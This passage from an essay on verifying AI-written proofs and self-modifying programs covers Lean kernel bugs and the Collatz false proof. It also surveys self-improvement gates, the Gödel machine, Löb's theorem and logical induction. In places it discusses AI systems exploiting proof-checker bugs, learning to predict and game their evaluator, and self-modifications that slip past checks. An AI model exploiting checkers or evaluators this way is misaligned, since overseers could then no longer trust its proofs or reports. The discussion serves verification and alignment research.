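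People found all these errors by looking for them, so the errors do not quite answer Paulson's question about false proofs that a second checker had caught in practice. They do show that a second checker catches many kernel bugs but not all. The second checker's independence also matters. The checker lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because its author had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

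### Four questions for an AI-written proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 45 percent came with Lean code. The Xena Project, a blog that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard runs, responded in November with four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four:

1. "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"
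2. "Does the code compile?"
3. "Does the code prove the theorem as stated?"
4. "Does the code exploit a bug in Lean’s official kernel?"

Answering the second question can take a lot of computing power, because the code has to be compiled. When Anthropic asked for an opinion on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer at hand ran out of memory, and compiling the proof required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Xena Project also recommends compiling such code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, because unknown code could delete files.

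A tool called comparator helps with the third question. Someone writes the intended statement in a trusted file and lists the axioms that a proof may use. The tool then checks in a sandbox whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement from those axioms. Lean's manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. Running several up-to-date kernels helps with the fourth question. The Collatz file would have passed comparator at the time, even with the old version of nanoda as a second checker.

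No program can settle whether a formal statement matches the original claim, because the original is in ordinary language. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper might assume so. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

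Even an expert may struggle to compare the two statements. Axiom, an AI company, has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and understanding the theorem's statement requires reading roughly 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. It considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false. That is reasonable for an honest mistake in a hard theorem, but it would not rule out a mistake like the one in Karazoupis's statement, which made the proof easy.

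### Unread proofs and physical machines

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of such proofs long before AI could write them. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, explain it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and this exposes mistakes. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this with them, and so could not earn the same trust.

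"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was right that nobody would read the proofs. No one is going to read 600,000 lines about one file-reading library, but a proof assistant's kernel checks every line. The paper's argument now applies better to the parts that a kernel cannot judge. People still have to read the specification and discuss whether it is the right one, and they have to look for faults in the kernel. This kind of social process exposed the Collatz disproof, which lasted three days before someone curious about it refuted it.

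The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. Claims about what that process will do are empirical, like claims about whether a bridge will hold, so no proof can make them certain. Computer scientists wrote angry letters in response, and some felt that Fetzer was attacking a claim nobody had made.

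lean-zip supports Fetzer's distinction. The theorem about compressing and decompressing remained true while the runtime was overwriting memory, because the theorem is about mathematical functions and the overflow happened in a real machine. But it does not follow that the proof is useless in practice. If the compiler, runtime and hardware carry out the definitions correctly, the running program has the property that the theorem describes. That "if" is an empirical claim that engineers can test, and the same runtime supports every program in the language, so they don't have to start again for each one.

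### Who verifies the verifier?

People can make mistakes in verification software as in any other software, so it needs to be verified too. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, developed this argument in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). Each verifier needs another to check it, without end, so he concluded that nobody can verify a proof or a program with complete certainty.

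Complete certainty is impossible because every checker would itself need to be checked. But each new check can be less doubtful than the last, because a checker can be far smaller and simpler than what it checks. Many thousands of proofs also rely on the same kernel, the core of a proof assistant that checks each proof, so examining it benefits all of them.

Paulson argues for making kernels smaller still. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new kinds of data, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle, the proof assistant that Paulson helped create, instead constructs such definitions from a few basic axioms. If someone makes a mistake in the construction, the kernel rejects the result. Paulson admits that this is tedious and that Isabelle has had bugs too. Lean's developers have since moved toward this approach. Breitner wrote a tool that rebuilds Lean's data definitions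 from a few basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions behave the same way. The tool caught both false proofs based on stored equalities.

Another reply is to prove the checker correct, as Breitner and Claude did with con-leche. The proof is meant to rule out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The verified checker is still fast. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. Breitner describes how mathematicians turned to it in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

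This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. But the bugs that Selsam found require deliberately constructed input, so a proof written in good faith would be very unlikely to trigger one. Other checkers can also check the same proof.

con-leche still depends on the compiler that turns it into machine code. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how a compiler could betray its users without leaving any sign in its source code. Suppose someone changes a compiler so that it does two extra things. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both of these tricks to the new version. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source code, and every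 later compiler will still contain them. Reading the source, or proving it correct, would not reveal anything.

David A. Wheeler developed a defense called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is a suspect compiler that is said to result from compiling the source code S with A itself, and T is a compiler that someone else wrote.

1. Compile S with T, which gives a new compiler, X.
2. Compile S again with X, which gives another compiler, Y.
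3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

T and A translate programs differently, so the machine code of X will not look like that of A. But if A has not been tampered with, X and A both do what S specifies, so they produce the same output from the same input. Given S, A produces a copy of itself and X produces Y, so Y and A must be identical. If A contains Thompson's tricks, Y will lack them and differ from A, unless T contains the same tricks. The method also requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input. It shows that A matches its source code, but somebody still has to check that the source code is right.

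Lean's developers use a related idea against accidental compiler bugs. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's method. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes. De Moura thinks they are very unlikely to share a bug, so a false proof would be unlikely to pass both.

### How much doubt is left

A valid proof removes the chance that the proved code breaks its specification, leaving the chance that something outside the proof is wrong. Write s for the probability that the specification omits something important, e for a wrong description of the environment, u for a fault in unproved code, r for a fault in the compiler, runtime or hardware, and k for a kernel that accepted an invalid proof. The probability that at least one of these things has happened is at most

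s + e + u + r + k.

This holds even if the problems are related. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 2 percent, e and u are 1 percent each, r is 0.1 percent and k is 0.01 percent. The total is then at most 4.11 percent. A kernel ten times as reliable would reduce that to 4.101 percent, while halving the risk of a bad specification would reduce it to 3.11 percent. Real figures are scarce, but the bugs in CompCert, lean-zip and the distributed systems were all outside the proved code, and none involved a kernel accepting a false proof.

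These probabilities rise if someone is looking for weaknesses. If two checkers each accept one random invalid proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept about one in a million. But the Collatz disproof combined a weakness in one checker with a weakness in the other, and when both weaknesses exist, a capable attacker can succeed every time. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof might exploit such weaknesses too, although as of December 2026 Breitner had not seen one try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

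People who work on these tools disagree about how likely AI systems are to produce false proofs that fool experts. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Max, who works on formal methods and computer security, bet $256 that within a year a false AI-written Lean proof would pass the checking tool comparator and fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for a living, took the other side. He expects AI systems to find more bugs and use them to cheat, but he thinks a false proof would look suspicious to anyone who examined it with Lean's own tools.

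## Checking each change a program makes to itself

The proofs described so far are about programs whose code stays the same. The usual methods of proof also work for programs that rewrite themselves, if they cover the changing code as well as the changing data. Self-modification doesn't let a program compute anything that a fixed program couldn't. But a proof about only the first version of a program may not apply to the second, which is one reason people doubt that anyone could verify a self-modifying AI.

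### Code as data

The small language of counters described earlier had three instructions and an interpreter that could be proved correct. Its designer could add a fourth instruction that replaces one line of the running program with another, which would let programs rewrite themselves. The interpreter stores the program's lines in memory, as it does the counters, so it can carry out the new instruction by changing stored data, without changing its own text.

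An interpreter can run any self-modifying program in this way, so a fixed program can compute whatever a self-modifying one can. Ordinary computers already work like this. They keep programs and data in the same memory, and the processor, whose circuits stay the same, acts as the interpreter. Rice's theorem therefore applies to self-modifying programs just as it does to fixed ones. A proof still needs an invariant, but one that holds for every version of the code the program could reach.

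For example, the bakery might let its program improve the way it handles orders. The program keeps the instructions for handling an order in a variable called `handler`:

```
x = 500
handler = "if order <= x: x = x - order"
for each order:
    run handler
    if there is a proposal and gate(proposal) is "accept":
        handler = proposal
```

The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change. This gate accepts a proposed handler only after establishing that the handler never makes a nonnegative x negative and changes nothing except x. The invariant is that x is at least zero, the stored handler has both of these properties, and the rest of the program is the same as at the start.

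- **Start.** x is 500, and the first handler subtracts an order only if the order is no larger than x.
- **Each order.** The handler has both properties, so x stays at zero or more and nothing else changes.
- **Each change.** The gate accepts only handlers that have both properties.

This proof covers every version the program will ever have. The gate must check what else a proposal changes, because otherwise a new handler could keep x above zero while replacing the gate with one that accepts everything, and the next handler could then do anything.

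### A compiler that rewrites its own jumps

Researchers have proved real self-modifying machine code correct. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), credits R. Gerth with first proposing how to do this. In 1991 Gerth suggested that a proof should treat all code as data. He tried this on a few small examples in a toy language and was unsure whether it would work for larger programs. In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg developed a method for more realistic machine languages. They used it to verify many small programs in Coq, some of which generate new code while they run.

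Myreen went on to verify a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program is running. Languages such as Java and C# rely on compilers like this for their speed. Myreen's compiler handles a simple language with eight instructions, and one version of it keeps changing the machine code it has already produced:

1. When the compiler reaches a jump, it does not translate the code at the jump's destination. It inserts a call back to the compiler instead.
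2. The first time the program reaches that call, the compiler translates the code at the destination, unless it has already done so.
3. The compiler then overwrites the call with a direct jump to the translated code.

The machine code in memory therefore depends on the input, because a jump changes only if the program takes it. Myreen's invariant allows for this by requiring every jump to be either a call that gives the compiler the right destination or a direct jump to a correct translation. It also requires the compiler itself to still be in memory. Overwriting a call replaces one permitted form with the other, so the invariant stays true. So if the original program stops, the machine code also stops with the same result, as long as there is enough memory.

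Self-modification roughly doubled the length of this part of the proof, to 2,550 lines. A simpler version, which translates the whole program before running it, took 1,231. Myreen also had to consider a hardware problem that Cai and colleagues had ignored. A processor keeps copies of some instructions in a small, fast memory called the instruction cache, so it may run an old copy after a program has overwritten the original. Intel's manual was ambiguous about what prevents this, so Myreen assumed only that one kind of jump clears the cache.

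Myreen knew in advance what kinds of changes the compiler would make. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes programs that merely modify themselves, as some viruses do to avoid detection, from programs that become better at improving themselves. A program of the second kind would propose changes its designers had not foreseen, so a guarantee about it would depend on the check that each change must pass.

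### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate can recognize exactly the changes that improve a program. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The gate compares the current program with a proposed replacement and must always give an answer. It is sound if it accepts only replacements with a higher score, and complete if it accepts all such replacements.

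If p outputs 0, its score is 0. Now someone proposes this replacement:

```
candidate():
    if gate(p, candidate) is "accept":
        output 0
    else:
        output 1
```

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate is not complete. A gate that always reaches a decision therefore cannot be both sound and complete.

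Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean. They acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and they see the candidate as a model of a practical problem, in which a system learns to predict its evaluator and exploits it. But the theorem is a weak argument against a cautious gate, because rejecting the candidate rules out only one way of outputting 1. A sound gate can still accept a one-line program that simply outputs 1.

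They also show that the problem remains in an easier task, where a searcher looks through a list of proposals and only has to pick one improvement, if there is one. The searcher may even read the program that produces the list. But the first proposal could be a program that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and all the others could be copies of p. If the searcher picks the first proposal, it has picked a program no better than p. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

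Randomness does not help either. If a gate that flips coins gave the right answer about every proposal with a probability of at least two-thirds, a computer could simulate it on every possible sequence of flips (1,024 sequences for ten flips). The computer could then accept the proposal if at least half of the sequences led to acceptance. This procedure would always be right without flipping any coins, and the theorem rules out such a procedure.

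Keeping the gate secret makes the candidate harder to write, because the candidate has to run the gate. But a suitable candidate still exists, and a system can learn to predict a secret gate's decisions from its past ones. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person, so people might do better, but this isn't evidence that they would.

### How time limits help, and what they miss

A gate can be both sound and complete if it depends only on what programs do within a fixed time. For example, a program's bounded score could be 1 if it outputs 1 within a million steps, and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals and the time to produce each one are also limited, a searcher can run every proposal for a million steps and pick the first whose bounded score is higher than p's. The searcher always finishes, picks only programs that improve on p by this score, and finds one whenever the proposals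 include one.

The self-referential candidate no longer works. To do the opposite of what the searcher decides, it would have to run the searcher, which takes more than a million steps because the searcher itself runs programs for that long. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0, so not picking it is correct.

However, these guarantees cover only the bounded score, which counts the tasks that a version of the program solves within the time limit. Moser and colleagues prove that the true score, which counts all the tasks a version solves however long it takes, can fall while the bounded score rises. Their example has four versions of a program and six tasks.

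| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the program solve one task faster but get another task wrong. The gate counts the gain but not the loss, because the program was already too slow on the second task to get credit. The gate therefore accepts all three updates, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. This happens even though none of the programs refers to the gate or tries to exploit it.

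The gate worked as specified, but the specification left out slow answers, much as the bakery's specification left out the width of the display. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would show that version 0 solves six tasks and version 1 only five. They do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing changes adapted to the schedule of these evaluations. The time-limited benchmarks that developers use to judge changes to AI systems can have the same weakness.

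### Gates that demand a proof

A gate can instead accept a change only if it comes with a proof that a fixed checker has verified. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. In *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its entire initial code and a utility function, a formula for what it should achieve. The axioms can also include whatever its designers know about its environment. Part of the program searches systematically for proofs. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would increase the machine's expected utility, the machine makes that rewrite.

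The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites. *Gödel Machines* therefore calls each rewrite "globally optimal", although it is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. The machine may rewrite any part of itself. According to *2006* (2007), an overview of the history and future of AI, this includes rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. Such a rewrite could make sense if the machine proved that further searching was not worth the resources it would use.

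If the axioms are true and the checker is sound, this gate accepts only improvements. But Moser and colleagues prove that any gate of this kind must miss infinitely many improvements. For example, suppose p searches for a contradiction in ZFC and outputs 1 if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, p runs forever, so replacing it with a program that outputs 1 would be an improvement. But a gate that uses ZFC cannot accept this change, because ZFC cannot prove that p runs forever.

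A gate with stronger axioms could accept that change but would still miss infinitely many others. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the gate as a list. Anyone could then determine whether a given program outputs 1 by running it while waiting for the gate to accept the one-line program as better. Either the program would output 1 or the gate would accept the one-line program, which would give an algorithm that Rice's theorem rules out.

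This limitation may not matter much in practice, because designers would rarely start with a program like p. A more serious difficulty is proving that a rewrite will improve results in the real world. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the assumption that an AI could prove this "impractical".

That is a fair criticism of the Gödel machine, but a gate can require a proof of something much simpler. The bakery's gate requires a proof only that a handler never takes x below zero and changes nothing except x. Tests can then show whether the handler is an improvement. If the tests are misleading, the program may get worse at its job, but x will still never fall below zero. A gate could also have prevented the decline in the six-task example by requiring a proof that each new version eventually solves every task the old version solved, which would have ruled out the first update.

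### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify that a general AI will stay safe as it modifies itself. The argument uses an update rule, an algorithm that takes any program and produces its next version. The central theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe and remains unsafe after an update, and that programs that behave alike have next versions that behave alike. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status after an update.

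The theorem rules out one algorithm that works for every program, but it still allows a proof that a particular program will stay safe as its behavior changes. It therefore does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. Suppose that a program is safe if it always returns a number and never returns 100, and that each update adds 1 to whatever the program returns. A program that always returns 99 is safe but its next version is not, so the theorem applies to this update rule. But if the first version always returns 101, later versions return 102, 103 and so on. The behavior changes with every update, yet a one-line induction proves that every version is safe.

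The theorem does not apply to an update rule that installs a proposed version only if a sound checker has verified a proof that the version is safe, and otherwise keeps the current version. This is because the theorem assumes a rule that sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and this rule never does.

Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting the update rule could avoid the theorem, though it would somewhat limit the system's ability to improve itself. But Gumbau Mezquita says that attaching proofs to changes does not solve the logical problem, because there is no general guarantee that checking each new version gives the right result. A proof checker can provide that guarantee for the versions it approves, though it cannot approve every safe version. If nobody finds a proof, the old version stays in use.

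Gumbau Mezquita also describes a period after each change when the new version is already acting but the check has not finished. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, the system can avoid this by waiting, though waiting may have significant drawbacks. Under another of the paper's theorems, which limits testing but not proof, a series of versions can pass a check every time while failing on other inputs if the check looks only at a program's behavior on finitely many inputs.

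A supervisor does not have to be as capable as the system it checks. Rocq's kernel is far simpler than Claude, but it checked the 600,000-line proofs that Claude wrote about file-reading libraries. Another argument against using a second general AI to supervise the first is that the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. That argument depends on each supervisor having to be as capable as the system it checks.

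### Ten million changes

Even a very reliable gate may not be reliable enough if a program changes itself often. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that if every self-modification has its own independent chance of corrupting an AI's goals, the AI will almost certainly go wrong eventually. If the chance of an error is one in a million for each change, the probability of making 10^7 changes without an error is

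(1 − 10^−6)^(10^7) ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 0.005 percent. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the chance of an error per change would have to be about one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, it would take about three billion changes without an error to be confident that a process was that reliable.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the chance of an error stays the same. If later versions are better at checking their changes, the chance might fall. For example, if it starts at one in a million and halves with each change, the chance of ever making an error is at most

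10^−6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 × 10^−6.

A slower decline might not be enough. If the chance of an error at the nth change is 10^−6/n, the expected number of errors grows without limit, although it is only about 0.000017 after 10^7 changes. Nobody knows whether the chance would fall at all, because later versions might also be more complicated and harder to check.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is not the case if a single fixed proof checker approves every change. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the checker has a flaw that lets it accept an invalid proof. If it has no such flaw, every change it accepts meets the specification, however many there are. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds at most one in a million to the risk of the whole series. Yudkowsky similarly thought it looked possible to avoid a separate risk for each change because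 computer chips are highly deterministic.

The risk depends on the chance that the checker has any flaw, not on the chance that a typical proof triggers it, because a system that makes ten million proposals has many opportunities to come across a flaw. A system that searches for flaws may find even an obscure one, as people and AI models did with Lean's kernel. All the proposals also share the risk of a mistake in the specification, which even a perfect checker would not reduce.

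Hardware faults are different because they can affect each check separately. If faults make the checker wrongly approve one change in 10^12, 10^7 changes add a risk of about 10^−5, which is ten times the risk from the flaw. Checking every proof on two independent machines would greatly reduce this risk.

Not every error would be permanent, since engineers can often repair an ordinary bug later. Yudkowsky was concerned with errors in an AI's goals, which are more dangerous because an AI with changed goals might have no reason to change them back.

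### When the checker is unsure

In 2013, Jacob Steinhardt responded to the worry that undecidability prevents a program from checking its own changes. He pointed out that software for analyzing programs can prove that a program meets its specification, give a counterexample showing that it does not, or report that it is unsure. If an AI gets the answer "unsure" about a change to its own code, it can reject that change and try another.

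The AI also chooses which changes to propose, so it can choose ones that are easy to check. Steinhardt's example was a program that replaces the part of itself that chooses actions. The checker divides the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups. It records that group A can lead to group B if at least one state in A can lead to a state in B. The recorded routes may include some that the program would never take, but they include every route it could take. So if no route leads to a group that contains a bad state, the change is safe.

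For the bakery, the groups could be "x is below zero", "x is zero" and "x is above zero". The original handler never takes x from zero or above to below zero. A handler that subtracts every order without first checking x could take x from zero to below zero, so the checker would not approve it.

Steinhardt acknowledged that a gate like this would reject some safe changes, but he did not think this was very restrictive. His reply answers the argument from Rice's theorem, since a gate can be sound without deciding every case. But rejecting a change is safe only if the current version is safe to keep using. If attackers have found a serious flaw in it, a gate that cannot verify any proposed repair leaves the flaw in place.

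A researcher who worked with MIRI told Steinhardt that MIRI's work started from requiring a proof for every change, and that undecidability was not what concerned them. They were studying a problem that arises when an AI builds a successor that will design and approve its own successors. The first AI cannot examine all the later designs, so it needs a general reason to trust its successor's reasoning. The bakery program doesn't face this problem because its gate never changes.

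## Whether a system can prove its successor trustworthy

The proof about the bakery's gate assumed that whatever the gate establishes is true. A program that designs and approves its own replacement might have to prove this rather than assume it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes that very difficult.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem, and let P be any sentence of arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, T proves P whenever T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".

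Anyone who trusts T believes, for every sentence P, that if T proves P, then P is true. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for sentences that T proves anyway. If T proved it for "0 = 1", T would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove it for every sentence.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem in a few steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Let S be T with the extra axiom "not P".
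2. S proves that T does not prove P. If T did, P would be true, which contradicts the extra axiom.
3. T proves P exactly when adding "not P" to T leads to a contradiction. So "T does not prove P" amounts to "S is consistent", and S has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, S must be inconsistent. So "not P" contradicts T's axioms, and T proves P.

Real programs have to stop searching for a proof at some point, but a version of Löb's theorem covers them too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to two copies of a program that play a game. Each copy reads the other's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, of length k or less, that the other will cooperate. Both copies cooperate when k is large, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. It is easy to prove that both will cooperate if such a proof exists,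 and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that the proof does exist, so both copies find it. Andrew Critch derived the bounded theorem in 2019 from four assumptions about how efficiently a theory can handle its own proofs. The 2026 paper replaces one of these assumptions with a theorem.

### Program A and program B

Löb's theorem helps the two copies cooperate, but it makes it harder for a program to approve a successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

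Suppose that program A runs the bakery and acts only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that it will never take x, the number of loaves, below zero. A is considering whether to replace itself with program B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Replacing itself is also an action, so A needs a proof in T that it is safe. The natural argument has three steps:

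1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So every action B takes will be safe.

A can prove step 1 by examining B's code, but it cannot prove step 2. T easily proves that subtracting 600 from x is unsafe when x is 500. If T also proved step 2, T could prove that it has no proof that this action is safe. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible.

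If T is consistent, every action B takes will be safe, because a consistent theory cannot prove a false statement of the form "this never happens". But A has no proof that B's actions will be safe, and A's rule requires one.

A could skip step 2 if it worked out everything B would ever do and proved each action safe in advance, but then there would be little point in building B. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the term "Vingean Principle" for the requirement that a theory of trust between agents allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed the same difficulty in "Vingean Reflection", a 2015 MIRI report.

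### Successors with weaker theories

A can approve B if B uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let T1 be T0 plus the axiom "T0 is consistent", T2 be T1 plus "T1 is consistent", and so on. If A uses T3 and B uses T2, A can prove that B will act safely. B can then approve a successor that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0, so after three replacements none of the added axioms remain.

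This is less restrictive than it sounds. A short program can list ten million such axioms, and someone who believes that PA is true has good reason to believe all of them. A could even start with the whole infinite list and choose how many axioms to pass on to B, so the number of generations would be finite but as large as A chose. A stranger drawback is that every improved version has to reason in a weaker theory than the version it replaces.

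Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways to continue the chain forever. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they gave two constructions in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's theory falls below a chosen strength. One way to build such a chain uses the possible proofs in ZFC, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let theory n be PA plus this axiom:

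"If none of the first n proofs in ZFC ends in a contradiction, theory n + 1 is consistent."

Each theory refers to the next, but Gödel's methods let us define them all at once. PA can check the first n proofs one by one, so theory n proves that theory n + 1 is consistent. A program that uses theory 1 can therefore approve a successor that uses theory 2, and so on without end. If ZFC is consistent, so are all these theories.

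This chain works, but it is a trick. The obvious reason to believe its axioms is that ZFC is consistent, and anyone who believes that can already trust safety proofs in PA. The theories still get weaker, though never weaker than PA. Each program also proves only that its successor's theory is consistent, which is enough to trust a proof that "x never falls below zero" but not a proof that "the order eventually leaves the shop".

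### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. A program might therefore be able to assign a high probability to its successor being trustworthy even when it cannot prove it.

Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial way around this result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They showed that a language that cannot define its own truth can still describe the probabilities of its own sentences. They require that whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

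The sentence G, "the probability of G is below 0.5", shows how this avoids a paradox. If the probability of G were 0.3, the system would be certain that it was between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain of G, so the probability would be 1. If the probability were 0.7, the system would be certain that G was false, so the probability would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. At 0.5, the system is certain that the probability is very close to 0.5 but uncertain whether it is below 0.5.

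The cost is that no program can calculate these probabilities. Suppose a program could estimate them as closely as anyone liked, and that every theorem of T had probability 1 and every sentence T refutes had probability 0. Then consider this program:

```
defiant():
    estimate the probability of "defiant outputs 1" to within 0.25
    if the estimate is above 0.5:
        output 0
    else:
        output 1
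```

If `defiant` outputs 1, T can prove this by listing the program's steps. The probability is then 1 and the estimate is at least 0.75, so `defiant` should have output 0. If it outputs 0, the estimate is at most 0.25, so it should have output 1.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) finds the same difficulty in several natural ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetical sentences. If every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because such a formula would also define truth. Under the most natural weaker requirement, the probabilities are definable but still not computable.

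Researchers at MIRI made the approach computable by letting the probabilities improve over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a "logical inductor", which sets a daily price for a share in every sentence. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. The prices count as reasonable if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits against them while risking only a limited amount. For example, *Logical Induction* (2016) considers a market that always sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents. A trader could buy one every day and gain 50 cents each time, so those prices are not reasonable.

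Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any theory whose theorems a computer can list, some program produces reasonable prices. A logical inductor has two properties that matter here:

- **Trust in the theory.** If T is consistent, the inductor eventually gives a probability near 0 to the claim that T will produce a contradiction within any specified time, even an extremely long one.
- **Trust in its later beliefs.** Suppose the inductor learns that it will later give a sentence a probability above 90 percent. Roughly speaking, it then gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90 percent now.

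The second property needs a restriction because of sentences like G. Suppose G is "my probability for G next week will be below 0.5". If the inductor learns that this probability will be above 0.5, it should conclude that G is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the inductor slightly imprecise information about its later probabilities.

These properties avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they are much weaker than a proof. They hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes, so the inductor might make many serious mistakes first. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their inductor uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions. Its trust applies to later versions of the same program, while A's successor is a different program.

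Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. In their simplest result, an agent chooses a complete plan for every situation, and its payoff depends only on how it behaves. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They call this unsatisfying because an agent that fixes everything in advance never has to trust anyone. For an agent that decides step by step, they prove a similar result only by assuming that its separate decisions fit together well. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and describe their results as sketches. Even a complete result of this kind would show only that an agent has no motive to change its goals, which could still be bad.

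*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) observes that people who build self-improving AI systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Some theories can prove their own consistency because they are too weak for Gödel's second theorem to apply. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) describes a family of these theories. They contain many true statements about numbers, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, which Gödel's method of building self-referring sentences requires.

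How much arithmetic a theory must give up to prove its own consistency depends on what counts as a proof. A theory can keep the fact that every two numbers have a sum if the consistency claim covers only proofs by semantic tableaux, which cannot use one proved result as a step in another proof. Willard's theories can prove that no ordinary proof leads to a contradiction only if they give up even the fact that every number has a next number. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) presents a similar result for set theory.

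These theories would be of little use to program A. For example, they cannot prove that the sum from 1 to n, which is n(n + 1)/2, exists for every n, because they lack products. Their proofs of their own consistency also provide no evidence for it, since Willard's theories include it as an axiom. Willard showed that this axiom does not cause a contradiction, though it would in PA.

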